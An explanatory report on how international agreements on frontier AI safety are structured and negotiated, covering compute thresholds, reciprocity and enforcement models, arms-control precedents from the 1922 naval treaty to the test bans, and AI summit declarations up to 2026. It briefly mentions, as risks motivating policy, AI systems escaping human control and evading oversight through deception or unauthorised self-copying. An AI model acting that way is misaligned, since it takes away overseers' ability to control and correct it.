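# How international agreements on frontier AI safety are structured and bargained over

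## What an AI agreement contains and how states bargain over one

In an international agreement on frontier AI safety, governments make commitments to one another about the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the time. A system at the frontier one year is ordinary a year or two later. The commitments vary widely in how much they demand. A government may promise to share test results, to warn another government of a serious incident, or to forbid the training of systems above a certain size. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals that researchers and campaigners have put forward since 2023. It notes that many existing initiatives consist of voluntary commitments or broad principles, whereas the proposals mostly envisage treaties with concrete duties.

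A state can regulate developers on its own territory, but it also faces risks from developers elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of an AI system that helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, or that escapes human control and causes damage worldwide. If only one state takes precautions against such a system, that state may fall behind its rivals and remain almost as exposed as before. Experts disagree about how likely or how near these events are. Scholefield and colleagues add two practical reasons for states to address the risks together: AI hardware has a global supply chain, so checking compliance will probably require foreign cooperation, and competition tempts each government to neglect safety.

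### Training compute

Any such agreement needs a rule for deciding which AI systems it covers. Most proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 4 × 10^18 in total. The chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in more than nine months.

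A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty or a ban applies. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a Biden administration executive order required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. Proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP from four such proposals, a ten-thousandfold range.

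Compute is an attractive basis for thresholds partly because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, and outsiders can count them more easily than they can judge the quality of a dataset. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. But this relationship is empirical and changes over time. As algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model with less compute, so increasingly capable systems fall below a fixed threshold. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the compute that developers spend refining a model after its main training run or running it for users. A threshold is best understood as a filter that picks out models for closer examination. Baker and colleagues similarly note that verifying a developer stayed below a given number of operations does not show whether that number was the right limit for the danger in question.

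### The parts of an agreement

The choice of parties affects how quickly states can reach an agreement and where it applies. PauseAI, a campaign group that has drafted a treaty proposal, prioritizes the United States and China, then the European Union. Two governments may agree sooner than fifty, but a treaty between two leaves developers free to work in countries that haven't joined.

Duties are what each party must do or refrain from doing, and they can differ between parties. In the AI proposals, governments usually impose them on developers. For example, a state might agree to make companies test a model for dangerous capabilities before developing it further, and to have auditors inspect the companies' security against theft. Thresholds determine when a duty begins, and one agreement may contain several. Tolga Bilge's draft, which Scholefield and colleagues describe, would reserve development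 above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping its commitments. Baker and colleagues divide it into two tasks: confirming that operators accurately described their declared uses of large computing clusters, and establishing that there are no undeclared uses. Possible methods range from security features inside chips to protected whistleblowers, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technical ones.

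An agreement also needs rules for who decides whether a breach has occurred and what the other parties may then do. Trager and others propose that an international organisation certify states, and that certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If an agreement has no rules for breaches, the injured party can still stop complying itself.

The remaining parts concern change over time. Amendment matters more here than in most fields because compute thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty to prohibit dangerous AI would have the parties meet at least once a year to review its thresholds. Heim and Koessler, who study compute thresholds, argue for revising them as often as every couple of months. Duration is how long the duties last. It may depend on a relaxation condition, which loosens a limit once the parties have met the condition.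 For example, Cass-Beggs and others propose to prohibit development at an "unacceptable" level of risk only until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Exit provisions determine how a state may leave and how much notice it must give.

### Declarations, treaties and framework conventions

Governments can put much the same commitments into instruments with quite different legal force. A political declaration is a joint statement that creates no legal duty. Ministers can issue one without ratification at home, and a government that later ignores it faces political consequences at most. A binding treaty creates legal obligations, so a party that breaks it violates international law, although there is no world government to make it comply.

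A framework convention is also a binding treaty, but the parties first agree on aims and institutions and leave detailed duties to later protocols. The best-known case is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which sets the aim of stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations and establishes a conference of the parties that can adopt protocols. A state can typically join the convention but decline a particular protocol.

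Opinion is divided on which form of agreement suits AI. Villalobos and Maas, legal scholars whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, favour a framework convention because it lets negotiators make some obligations precise and leave others general, depending on political will and technical certainty. To keep the convention from becoming too broad, they would list the intended protocols at the outset, with a timetable for negotiating them. Klein and Patrick doubt that governments can create major new agreements soon, given geopolitical competition and how slow negotiation and ratification are. They expect short-term progress to come from non-binding agreements and the promotion of norms.

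An agreement's depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise do, is distinct from its legal form. A treaty that obliges its parties to continue their present policies is binding but shallow, while a declaration that leads a government to open its laboratories to foreign testers is deeper for as long as the government abides by it.

### Reciprocity and balance

Governments usually want something in return, whatever form of agreement they choose. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in International Relations*, starts from the premise that states have no common authority above them, so they can cooperate only in ways consistent with sovereignty and self-help. Reciprocity seems to be one such way, but writers on trade, social exchange and game theory had used the word to mean different things. Keohane distinguishes two meanings in the article's abstract (International Organization,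 1986).

Specific reciprocity is the exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners. For example, one government might open a laboratory to inspectors on condition that another opens a comparable one in the same month. Diffuse reciprocity has a looser standard of equivalence, and the partner may be a group rather than a particular state. A government might share its safety research with a network of testing institutes without counting what each member sends back. Keohane explains that diffuse reciprocity depends on the group continuing to function successfully, and that norms of obligation largely replace exact accounting.

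Members who take without giving can exploit diffuse reciprocity. Under specific reciprocity, the partners must agree on what counts as equivalent, which is hard when one offers data about chips and the other offers access to models. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out that if they do not act at the same time, the party that moves first has to trust the other not to exploit it. Partners may also have a reason to delay. Keohane quotes a director-general of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, as saying that a country may gain by postponing its own trade liberalisation if the delay induces others to hasten theirs. A government could likewise hold back a useful AI safety measure in order to have something to trade.

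Balance is a separate demand that an agreement leave neither side in a worse position relative to the other. Equal duties do not guarantee it. Suppose state A has 100 units of computing power for AI and state B has 40. If both accept a ceiling of 40, A gives up 60 units and its entire lead, while B gives up nothing. If both cut by half, the ratio between them stays at 2.5 to 1, but A gives up 50 units and B only 20. A can object that the first arrangement is unbalanced, and B can object that the second makes its disadvantage permanent.

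Such complaints may express a fear for security or just a wish for better terms. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) limits the term "relative-gains problem" to cases where a state refuses a deal that would benefit it because it fears the other side will use its larger gain for military threats or economic extortion later. The problem blocks agreement only if the two states cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their current bargaining power. Fearon found little evidence of this fear in well-known studies of trade disputes, where governments were mostly bargaining for a larger share. The fear is more plausible with AI because the systems under negotiation have military uses, but a government also has good reason to present an ordinary demand as a matter of security.

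### When cheating takes time to detect

Suppose two states have agreed on terms that no outside party can enforce. In each period, say three months, each state either complies or cheats. The standard model is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has four possible payoffs per period. A state gets T if it cheats while the other complies, R if both comply, P if both cheat, and S if it complies while the other cheats, with T > R > P > S. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. This weight reflects both the state's patience and the chance that the agreement will still matter by then.

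Assume further that the other side discovers cheating only after k periods, and that both then cheat for good. A state that complies throughout receives R in every period, with a present value of

R / (1 − d).

A state that cheats receives T for k periods and P ever after, which is worth

[T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k] / (1 − d).

Compliance is at least as good if R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k. Rearranging gives the condition

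d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is what a state gains per period while its cheating goes unnoticed, and the denominator is the drop in its payoff once the other side responds. Fearon derives the equivalent condition in continuous time, with a detection lag in place of k. He assumes permanent retaliation for convenience and states that no substantive result depends critically on it.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4 = 0.50. If detection takes one period, d must be at least 0.50. If it takes four, d^4 must be at least 0.50, so d must be at least 0.84. Inspectors who find a violation after one quarter instead of four thus make the agreement safe for a much less patient pair of governments. The other terms matter too:

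| Illustrative case | Required d^k | Minimum d, k = 1 | Minimum d, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Larger prize for cheating (T = 9) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Worse outcome without a deal (P = −3) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Smaller share of the benefits (R = 2) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Each state has to satisfy the condition in the last row for itself, so an agreement is only as stable as the incentives of its less satisfied party. If two states split a joint benefit of 6 as 4 and 2, the state with 2 is the likely defector. An equal split would keep both in the agreement at a lower d. Fearon finds the same when both states would suffer equally without a deal. A state that would suffer badly without one will accept worse terms.

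The condition does not include S because the victim of cheating bears it, not the cheater. S still affects the decision to sign, since a government that expects to bear it for four quarters before discovering the cheating may prefer no agreement.

For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that retaliation restores the old position. A state that trains in secret for a year may emerge with a lead that the other cannot remove by resuming its own programme. In the formula, the cheater's later payoff is then higher than P. If that payoff is 2.5 instead of 1, the required d^k rises from 0.50 to 0.80. If it reaches R (3), the threat of retaliation no longer deters anyone who discounts the future at all, unless inspectors detect cheating instantly. Fearon makes the general point that conditional retaliation can fail when present conduct shifts future bargaining power.

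Governments that expect enforcement to fail have little reason to negotiate seriously. Fearon expects them to discuss how monitoring might become feasible, to "commit" themselves to vague texts (including some framework agreements), or not to bargain at all. Serious negotiations therefore tend to occur where enforcement already looks manageable. Negotiators in those cases argue mainly over terms, but that is poor evidence that cheating is a minor obstacle in general.

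### Why a longer future can delay agreement

According to the condition above, states that care more about the future can sustain more agreements. Many theorists concluded that a longer "shadow of the future" makes cooperation more likely. Fearon objects that states must first decide which agreement to enforce, and that states that care more about the future also have more reason to hold out for better terms.

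His model has two stages. In the first, two states both prefer either of two possible deals to none, but each prefers a different one. Each waits for the other to concede, and both are worse off without an agreement while they wait. Once one concedes, they move to the enforcement stage under the deal the other wanted. A state's preferred deal is worth more to it each year, and that advantage adds up if the deal lasts. A patient state also loses little by conceding next year instead of today, so it has more reason to hold out.

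In the equilibria with delay, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x − y is the difference between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are the states' yearly costs of having no agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future (a low r corresponds to a d close to 1). In Fearon's numerical example the better deal is worth 20 percent more to a state than the worse one, measured against no agreement, and r is 10 percent a year. The average wait is then one year, and the states settle within the first year about 63 percent of the time. At 5 percent the average wait becomes two years, and the chance of settling in the first falls to about 39 percent. The enforcement condition moves in the opposite direction: with other payoffs unchanged, halving r doubles the detection lag that an agreement can survive.

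The result also holds in a version of the model where neither state knows how much the other suffers without a deal. Holding out is then evidence of strength, since a state that suffers less can wait longer. But the model allows only two deals. When negotiators can offer any compromise in between, some bargaining models predict immediate agreement and others predict long delay.

Fearon's historical evidence is suggestive. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, the decisive concessions came only just before the US executive's negotiating authority expired. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, argued against giving up the bargaining power that came from greater American military potential, because the Soviet economy could not keep up the arms race indefinitely. Matthew Evangelista instead holds that most American officials in this period preferred the risks of an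 unconstrained arms race to any agreement they could conceivably have reached. Fearon concedes that he cannot measure leaders' discount rates well enough to test his most distinctive prediction, that more patient governments have more long standoffs.

Some features of a negotiation discourage delay. In talks among many states, a government that holds out risks the others concluding a deal without it, unless its participation is essential. The United States and China could each rely on being essential to most agreements on frontier AI. A shorter agreement also lowers the stakes, because whoever concedes will live with the worse terms for less time. But a known end date can undermine compliance. In the simplest version of the model, neither state has a reason to comply in the last period, so neither has a reason to comply in the period before, and so on back to the start. Keohane notes that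 this reasoning depends on perfect information, and that even a little uncertainty between the states can make reciprocity rational again.

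## Earlier arms agreements, from the naval ratios to the test bans

Writers on AI agreements draw many precedents from arms control, where governments have had to trade different kinds of assets and deter cheating without an outside enforcer. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses treaties on warships, missiles, nuclear and biological weapons and the environment to ask how a limit on AI might end. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Baruch Plan of 1946 and the nuclear test bans are older cases with a full record of what each side gave and refused.

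### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building expensive new battleships. Their delegates met in Washington in November 1921 with those of France and Italy, and within three months the five powers had signed a treaty limiting capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. The text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), sets these ceilings:

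| Party | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The parties also abandoned their capital-ship programmes and, with a few listed exceptions, agreed not to lay down new ones for ten years. The three largest navies had to scrap every capital ship, finished or unfinished, that the treaty did not expressly let them keep. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

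Ships suited this kind of limit because a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign attachés could watch, and no navy could keep one secret once it put to sea. The negotiators listed by name the ships each power could retain, initially 18 American, 22 British and 10 Japanese. They defined a standard displacement (the ship ready for sea, but without fuel or reserve feed water) so that all five navies would measure new ships the same way. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but each government promised to notify the others when it authorised a replacement, laid the keel and completed the ship. A navy had six months to make a condemned ship unfit for combat and eighteen months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target.

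Japan's delegation had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading its telegrams, so the US negotiators knew that Tokyo would accept less. One of the two concessions Japan obtained in return was keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship of 33,800 tons that the Americans had wanted scrapped as unfinished. The United States and Britain asked for compensation. The United States completed two more ships and scrapped two older ones, which raised its total from 500,650 to 525,850 tons, and Britain gained the right to build two new ships if it scrapped four old ones.

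The other was a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians on the American side and Hong Kong on the British. Hawaii was exempt, and so was Singapore, which lies west of the line the negotiators drew. Japan accepted a freeze on its outlying islands, including Formosa and the Kuriles, but not on its home islands. An American fleet fighting in Japanese waters would therefore have had no strong base nearer than Hawaii. This left Japan considerably better off in the waters it cared about most than its five-to-three disadvantage in total tonnage suggests.

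Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, argues that Japan also did well on tonnage, since it kept far more than its economy could have won in an open building race. But many Japanese naval officers regarded anything below 70 percent as unsafe, and the ratio as an insult.

The navies shifted their competition to whatever the treaty did not limit. It capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not cap their number, and the navies began building cruisers right up to those limits. A carrier counted towards the total only if it exceeded 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to stay below that. The parties extended the carrier rules to smaller ships in the 1930 London treaty, which the naval reference site NavWeaps reproduces as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Outsiders could also count ships more easily than they could check their tonnage.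 Naval Gazing alleges extensive Japanese cheating, and Finke writes that several parties broke the agreement either in spirit or outright.

Any party could end the Washington treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, with the last day of 1936 as the earliest end date. Japan, which by then wanted the same ceiling as Britain and the United States, gave notice in December 1934. It walked out of the next naval conference a year later, and only the United States, France and Britain signed the resulting treaty (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). They lowered the limit on battleship guns to 14 inches, on condition that the other Washington powers agreed to it (treaty copy, National Library of New Zealand). Japan did not agree, so the limit returned to 16 inches.

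### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was working hard to build its own. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting atomic energy under an International Atomic Development Authority. According to his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), the Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a weapon, beginning with uranium and thorium, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Ownership was meant to make inspection easier, because if only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, finding anyone else running one would be enough to prove a violation.

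The plan would take effect in stages set by the Authority's charter. During the talks, the United States would disclose only what other governments needed to understand the proposal. It would disclose more after ratification, once the Authority existed, and would hand over national control of its atomic activities stage by stage. It would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy only when the system of control was working and penalties for violations were in place.

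Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy their existing stocks within three months, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). They would consider how to make sure everyone observed the convention only after it was in operation (US Department of Energy, *Negotiating International Control*). Walter Bedell Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow, cabled home that the proposal obscured the basic issue, inspection (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

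Each order left one side exposed if the process stopped halfway. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners and given up its programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed the weapons it relied on to offset Soviet troops in Europe and had nothing left to trade for inspections. No one could have checked whether Soviet scientists had stopped work. In terms of the repeated game, each government was asking the other to risk the victim's payoff, S, for an unknown number of periods.

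The two sides also disagreed about who would punish a violator. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke the atomic agreement. He estimated that a government might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, too soon for a long debate. The American report on which he based his plan had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Time reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". A vote could hardly have made a great power submit to punishment without a war. The Soviet Union's allies were a minority at the United Nations, so the veto was its main protection against being outvoted.

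Moscow later softened its position on inspection. Documents from Stalin's archive, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. However, these bodies would have been part of the Security Council system, where the veto applied. At the end of December the commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A 1949 New Zealand parliamentary paper, held by the National Library of New Zealand, records a further Soviet offer to impose prohibition and control at the same time. This offer addressed the order of the steps but not the veto.

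Probably no sequence of stages would have worked. Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945, and Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference. According to the Department of Energy, the Americans never considered concessions on the Authority or its stages. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence against staged agreements between governments that both want the final stage.

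### How many inspections a year

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and all three suspended testing soon afterwards. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the talks through declassified American documents. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs had reported that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground ones down to five kilotons. An underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the American government wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet government at first wanted a veto over each visit.

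Khrushchev suggested in 1959 that an agreed annual number of visits would make a vote on each one unnecessary. Four more years of argument over the number followed:

| Period | US or Western figure | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | No more than 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (30 over seven years) | 2 or 3, perhaps to be withdrawn |

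The range of 12 to 20 comes from Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), and the American figure of seven comes from The Harvard Crimson. The last row comes from a press report that gives the Western offer only as "believed" (Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). Burr and Montford write that Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five inspections if the two sides could agree on how they would work.

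Kennedy's letter, dated 28 December 1962, shows how differently he and Khrushchev measured a concession. Khrushchev believed that the US negotiator Arthur Dean had offered between two and four inspections, but Dean maintained that he had mentioned only figures from eight to ten. Kennedy, measuring down from twenty, counted the reduction from twelve or more as a large step and hoped for an equivalent Soviet one. Khrushchev replied that inspections were unnecessary in principle, so accepting two or three was already "a serious step in your direction". The Soviet delegation broke off the follow-up talks on 31 January 1963, according to an *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian at the US State Department.

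The number of inspections allowed each year affected the chance of detecting a hidden test. Washington's figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect 20 percent of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. Suppose inspectors chose among them at random and always recognised a test when they visited its site. A state that hid one test would then face a 3 percent chance of discovery with three inspections, 7 percent with seven and 20 percent with twenty. If it hid five tests in the year, the chance of inspectors finding at least one would be 14, 31 or 68 percent. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events.

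These odds also depend on how many earthquakes could be mistaken for tests. With 50 unidentified events instead of 100, seven inspections would catch a single test 14 percent of the time. After a series of American underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Their work was so highly classified that several years passed before anyone found the error. The Soviet negotiators had rejected the new figures as a diversion, and they were right to challenge them.

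Both governments also cared about what inspectors would learn beyond whether a test had taken place. Eisenhower had valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable security measures on the way to a site, provided that inspectors could confirm they were in the right place. This answered the charge of spying en route, but a visit to a sensitive area would still have revealed something. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go on testing to keep American superiority, while Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argued that having no test ban was riskier than having an imperfectly verified one.

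### The hotline and the partial ban

On 20 June 1963 the two superpowers signed a much smaller agreement in Geneva, a memorandum to set up a direct link for emergencies. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, official messages between Moscow and Washington had taken hours to arrive. The link consisted of a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a reserve radio circuit through Tangier. Each side maintained the link on its own territory, supplied the other with teleprinters in its own alphabet and promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. These duties were identical and inexpensive, and neither government had to reveal a secret or give up a weapon. The incident channel that the United States and China have since announced for AI is a similar measure. The 1963 agreement did not oblige leaders to send truthful messages,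 or any messages at all. The link's first serious use came in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, followed on 5 August. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The negotiators left out other underground tests because they could not agree on them. The parties could detect explosions in the three banned environments with their own instruments, so they did not need inspectors on one another's soil.

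Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, but the Soviet Union rejected it and insisted on a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev continued to reject a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. Burr and Montford attribute the change to secret correspondence among the leaders and to a conciliatory speech by Kennedy that June. W. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, also thought that Khrushchev wanted a limited test ban treaty to isolate China, which was about to test its first bomb. The Soviet side tried and failed to attach a non-aggression pact. Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs by accepting their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

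The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three original parties, which together had carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. Burr and Montford call this a major success for public health, but also conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because underground testing became routine. France and China never signed. France later held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, and China held 23 up to 1980.

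### The comprehensive ban since 1996

Negotiators did not complete a comprehensive test ban treaty until 33 years later. India blocked consensus at the disarmament conference in Geneva, so the Australian ambassador, Richard Butler, took the text to the UN General Assembly instead. The assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against (Peace and Health Blog, 2026).

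The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in any environment. It also settles the old inspection dispute, at least on paper, by allowing inspections without an annual quota or a national veto. A party that suspects a test can request an inspection, which goes ahead if at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members approve. But inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. The CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in July 2026. Ratifications were still missing from nine of the 44 states: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

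The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Russia thus used specific reciprocity to undo a commitment. It still runs the 32 monitoring facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna, according to Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, in the interview *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*.

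More than 90 percent of the planned 337 monitoring facilities are in operation, and they have detected every test that North Korea has declared. The CTBTO counts ten occasions of testing since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. It credits the treaty with creating a nearly unchallenged norm against testing. The treaty was not solely responsible, since the major powers' moratorium dates from the early 1990s, before the treaty was ready to sign.

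The norm is also under strain. In late 2025 Donald Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny, and ordered American testing "on an equal basis". Russia answered that it would resume testing only if the United States did so first, AP reports in *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Floyd has called for China, Russia and the United States to ratify the treaty together, so that none of them has to go first.

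### Do small steps win?

The naval treaty was one of the deepest arms agreements, requiring three great powers to abandon their building programmes and scrap serviceable ships, yet negotiators finished it in under three months. It is a counterexample to the approach that the events of 1963 seem to support, which is to take the small agreement and leave the large one for later. Even the partial test ban was hard to get, since it had been on offer for four years before the Soviet Union accepted it.

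A limited agreement can also weaken the pressure for a broader one. Fear of fallout had driven much of the public campaign against testing, and the partial ban dealt with fallout but did little to restrain the arms race. We cannot know whether a comprehensive ban would have come sooner without it. The Joint Chiefs' conditions suggest that the partial ban's supporters in Washington had to commit more firmly to some tests in order to limit others.

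How much each side could see from outside explains these outcomes better than size does. Governments could observe battleships and atmospheric explosions without entering each other's territory, and they signed agreements on both. Checking uranium plants and underground tests would have required foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and the talks on those failed. The signed agreements also left governments free to compete in other areas, such as cruisers or underground tests. Four or five cases cannot prove a rule, and the comprehensive test ban shows that visibility is not enough. By the time Burr and Montford wrote, monitors could detect tests above one kiloton in any environment with high probability, but the treaty is still not in force because its ratification rule is demanding and a few governments oppose it.

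### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Finke finds the naval treaty relevant to AI because it put numerical limits on technology that did not yet exist, much as a compute threshold would. Chips, like warships, are physical objects that outsiders can count. But a training run produces no signal comparable to the shock waves or debris that a nuclear explosion sends across borders. An outside observer may see a data centre and estimate its power use without learning what it is computing.

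Trained models resemble warships even less. A navy that scrapped a battleship needed a shipyard and several years to replace it. A developer can copy a finished model onto storage drives and keep the copy after deleting the original in front of witnesses, so the scrapping rules of 1922 have no good equivalent for software. Baruch faced a similar problem, because knowledge of how to build a bomb was bound to spread, but a government still needed uranium to build one. Someone with a stolen model needs only enough chips to run it, usually far fewer than its developer needed to train it.

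Governments ordered the battleships and carried out the nuclear tests, so they could comply largely by changing their own orders. Private companies lead frontier AI development, so a government that signs a limit must impose it on firms with their own investors, customers and influence over policy. Finke expects such firms to work towards meeting any condition for loosening the limit, whether or not they have dealt with the danger that prompted it. The naval treaty is a modest precedent, since it made governments apply its size limits to warships built in their territory for foreign buyers.

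AI also changes much faster than fleets did. The 1922 treaty provided for a conference on technical developments after eight years, and a capital ship normally had to be twenty years old before a new one could replace it. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI models at about seven months and notes that one company completed a frontier data centre in about four months. Better engines and fire control could improve a battleship held to 35,000 tons, just as better algorithms can improve a model held under a compute threshold, but the naval improvements took years rather than months.

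## Summit pledges and joint testing of AI models, 2023–2026

Governments have so far dealt with frontier AI mostly through political declarations issued at four summits between November 2023 and February 2026. The four declarations differ in who signed them and in how much the signatories were willing to write about severe risks. Over the same period, a smaller group of governments set up public institutes to test AI models, and the institutes began running some tests together.

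### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight states and the European Union, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop national policies, which could differ between countries. The declaration did not require anyone to test a model, report an incident or stop any activity. A smaller group that did not include China agreed separately with leading companies that governments should have a role in testing models before and after release.

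At Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 states and the EU named two AI capabilities that could pose severe risks. These were meaningfully helping non-state actors to acquire chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance through deception or by self-copying without permission. The ministers committed to identifying the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. China took part in the ministerial session but did not sign.

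The proposals for shared thresholds never appeared in a summit text. The French government, which hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, widened the agenda to jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. About sixty signatories of the summit statement, including China and India, commended the earlier summits for their work on safety and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

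Both governments signed the next declaration, in New Delhi in February 2026. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) covers seven themes, from energy efficiency to skills. In the paragraph on security, the signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions, and say that deepening their understanding of potential security aspects "remains important". They also welcome a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks, the Trusted AI Commons. The paragraph does not mention catastrophic harm, thresholds or the testing of frontier models. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

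The declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day later than most observers expected, according to Fortune (2026). Its security paragraph was already in the revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026), and delegates did not change it in the remaining eleven days.

| Summit | Endorsed by | Notable refusals | On severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
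| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | No leading AI power | Recognises possible catastrophic harm; promises joint work to understand it |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 states and the EU | China | Names two dangerous capabilities; promises to identify thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 states and organisations | United States, Britain | Notes the earlier voluntary commitments |
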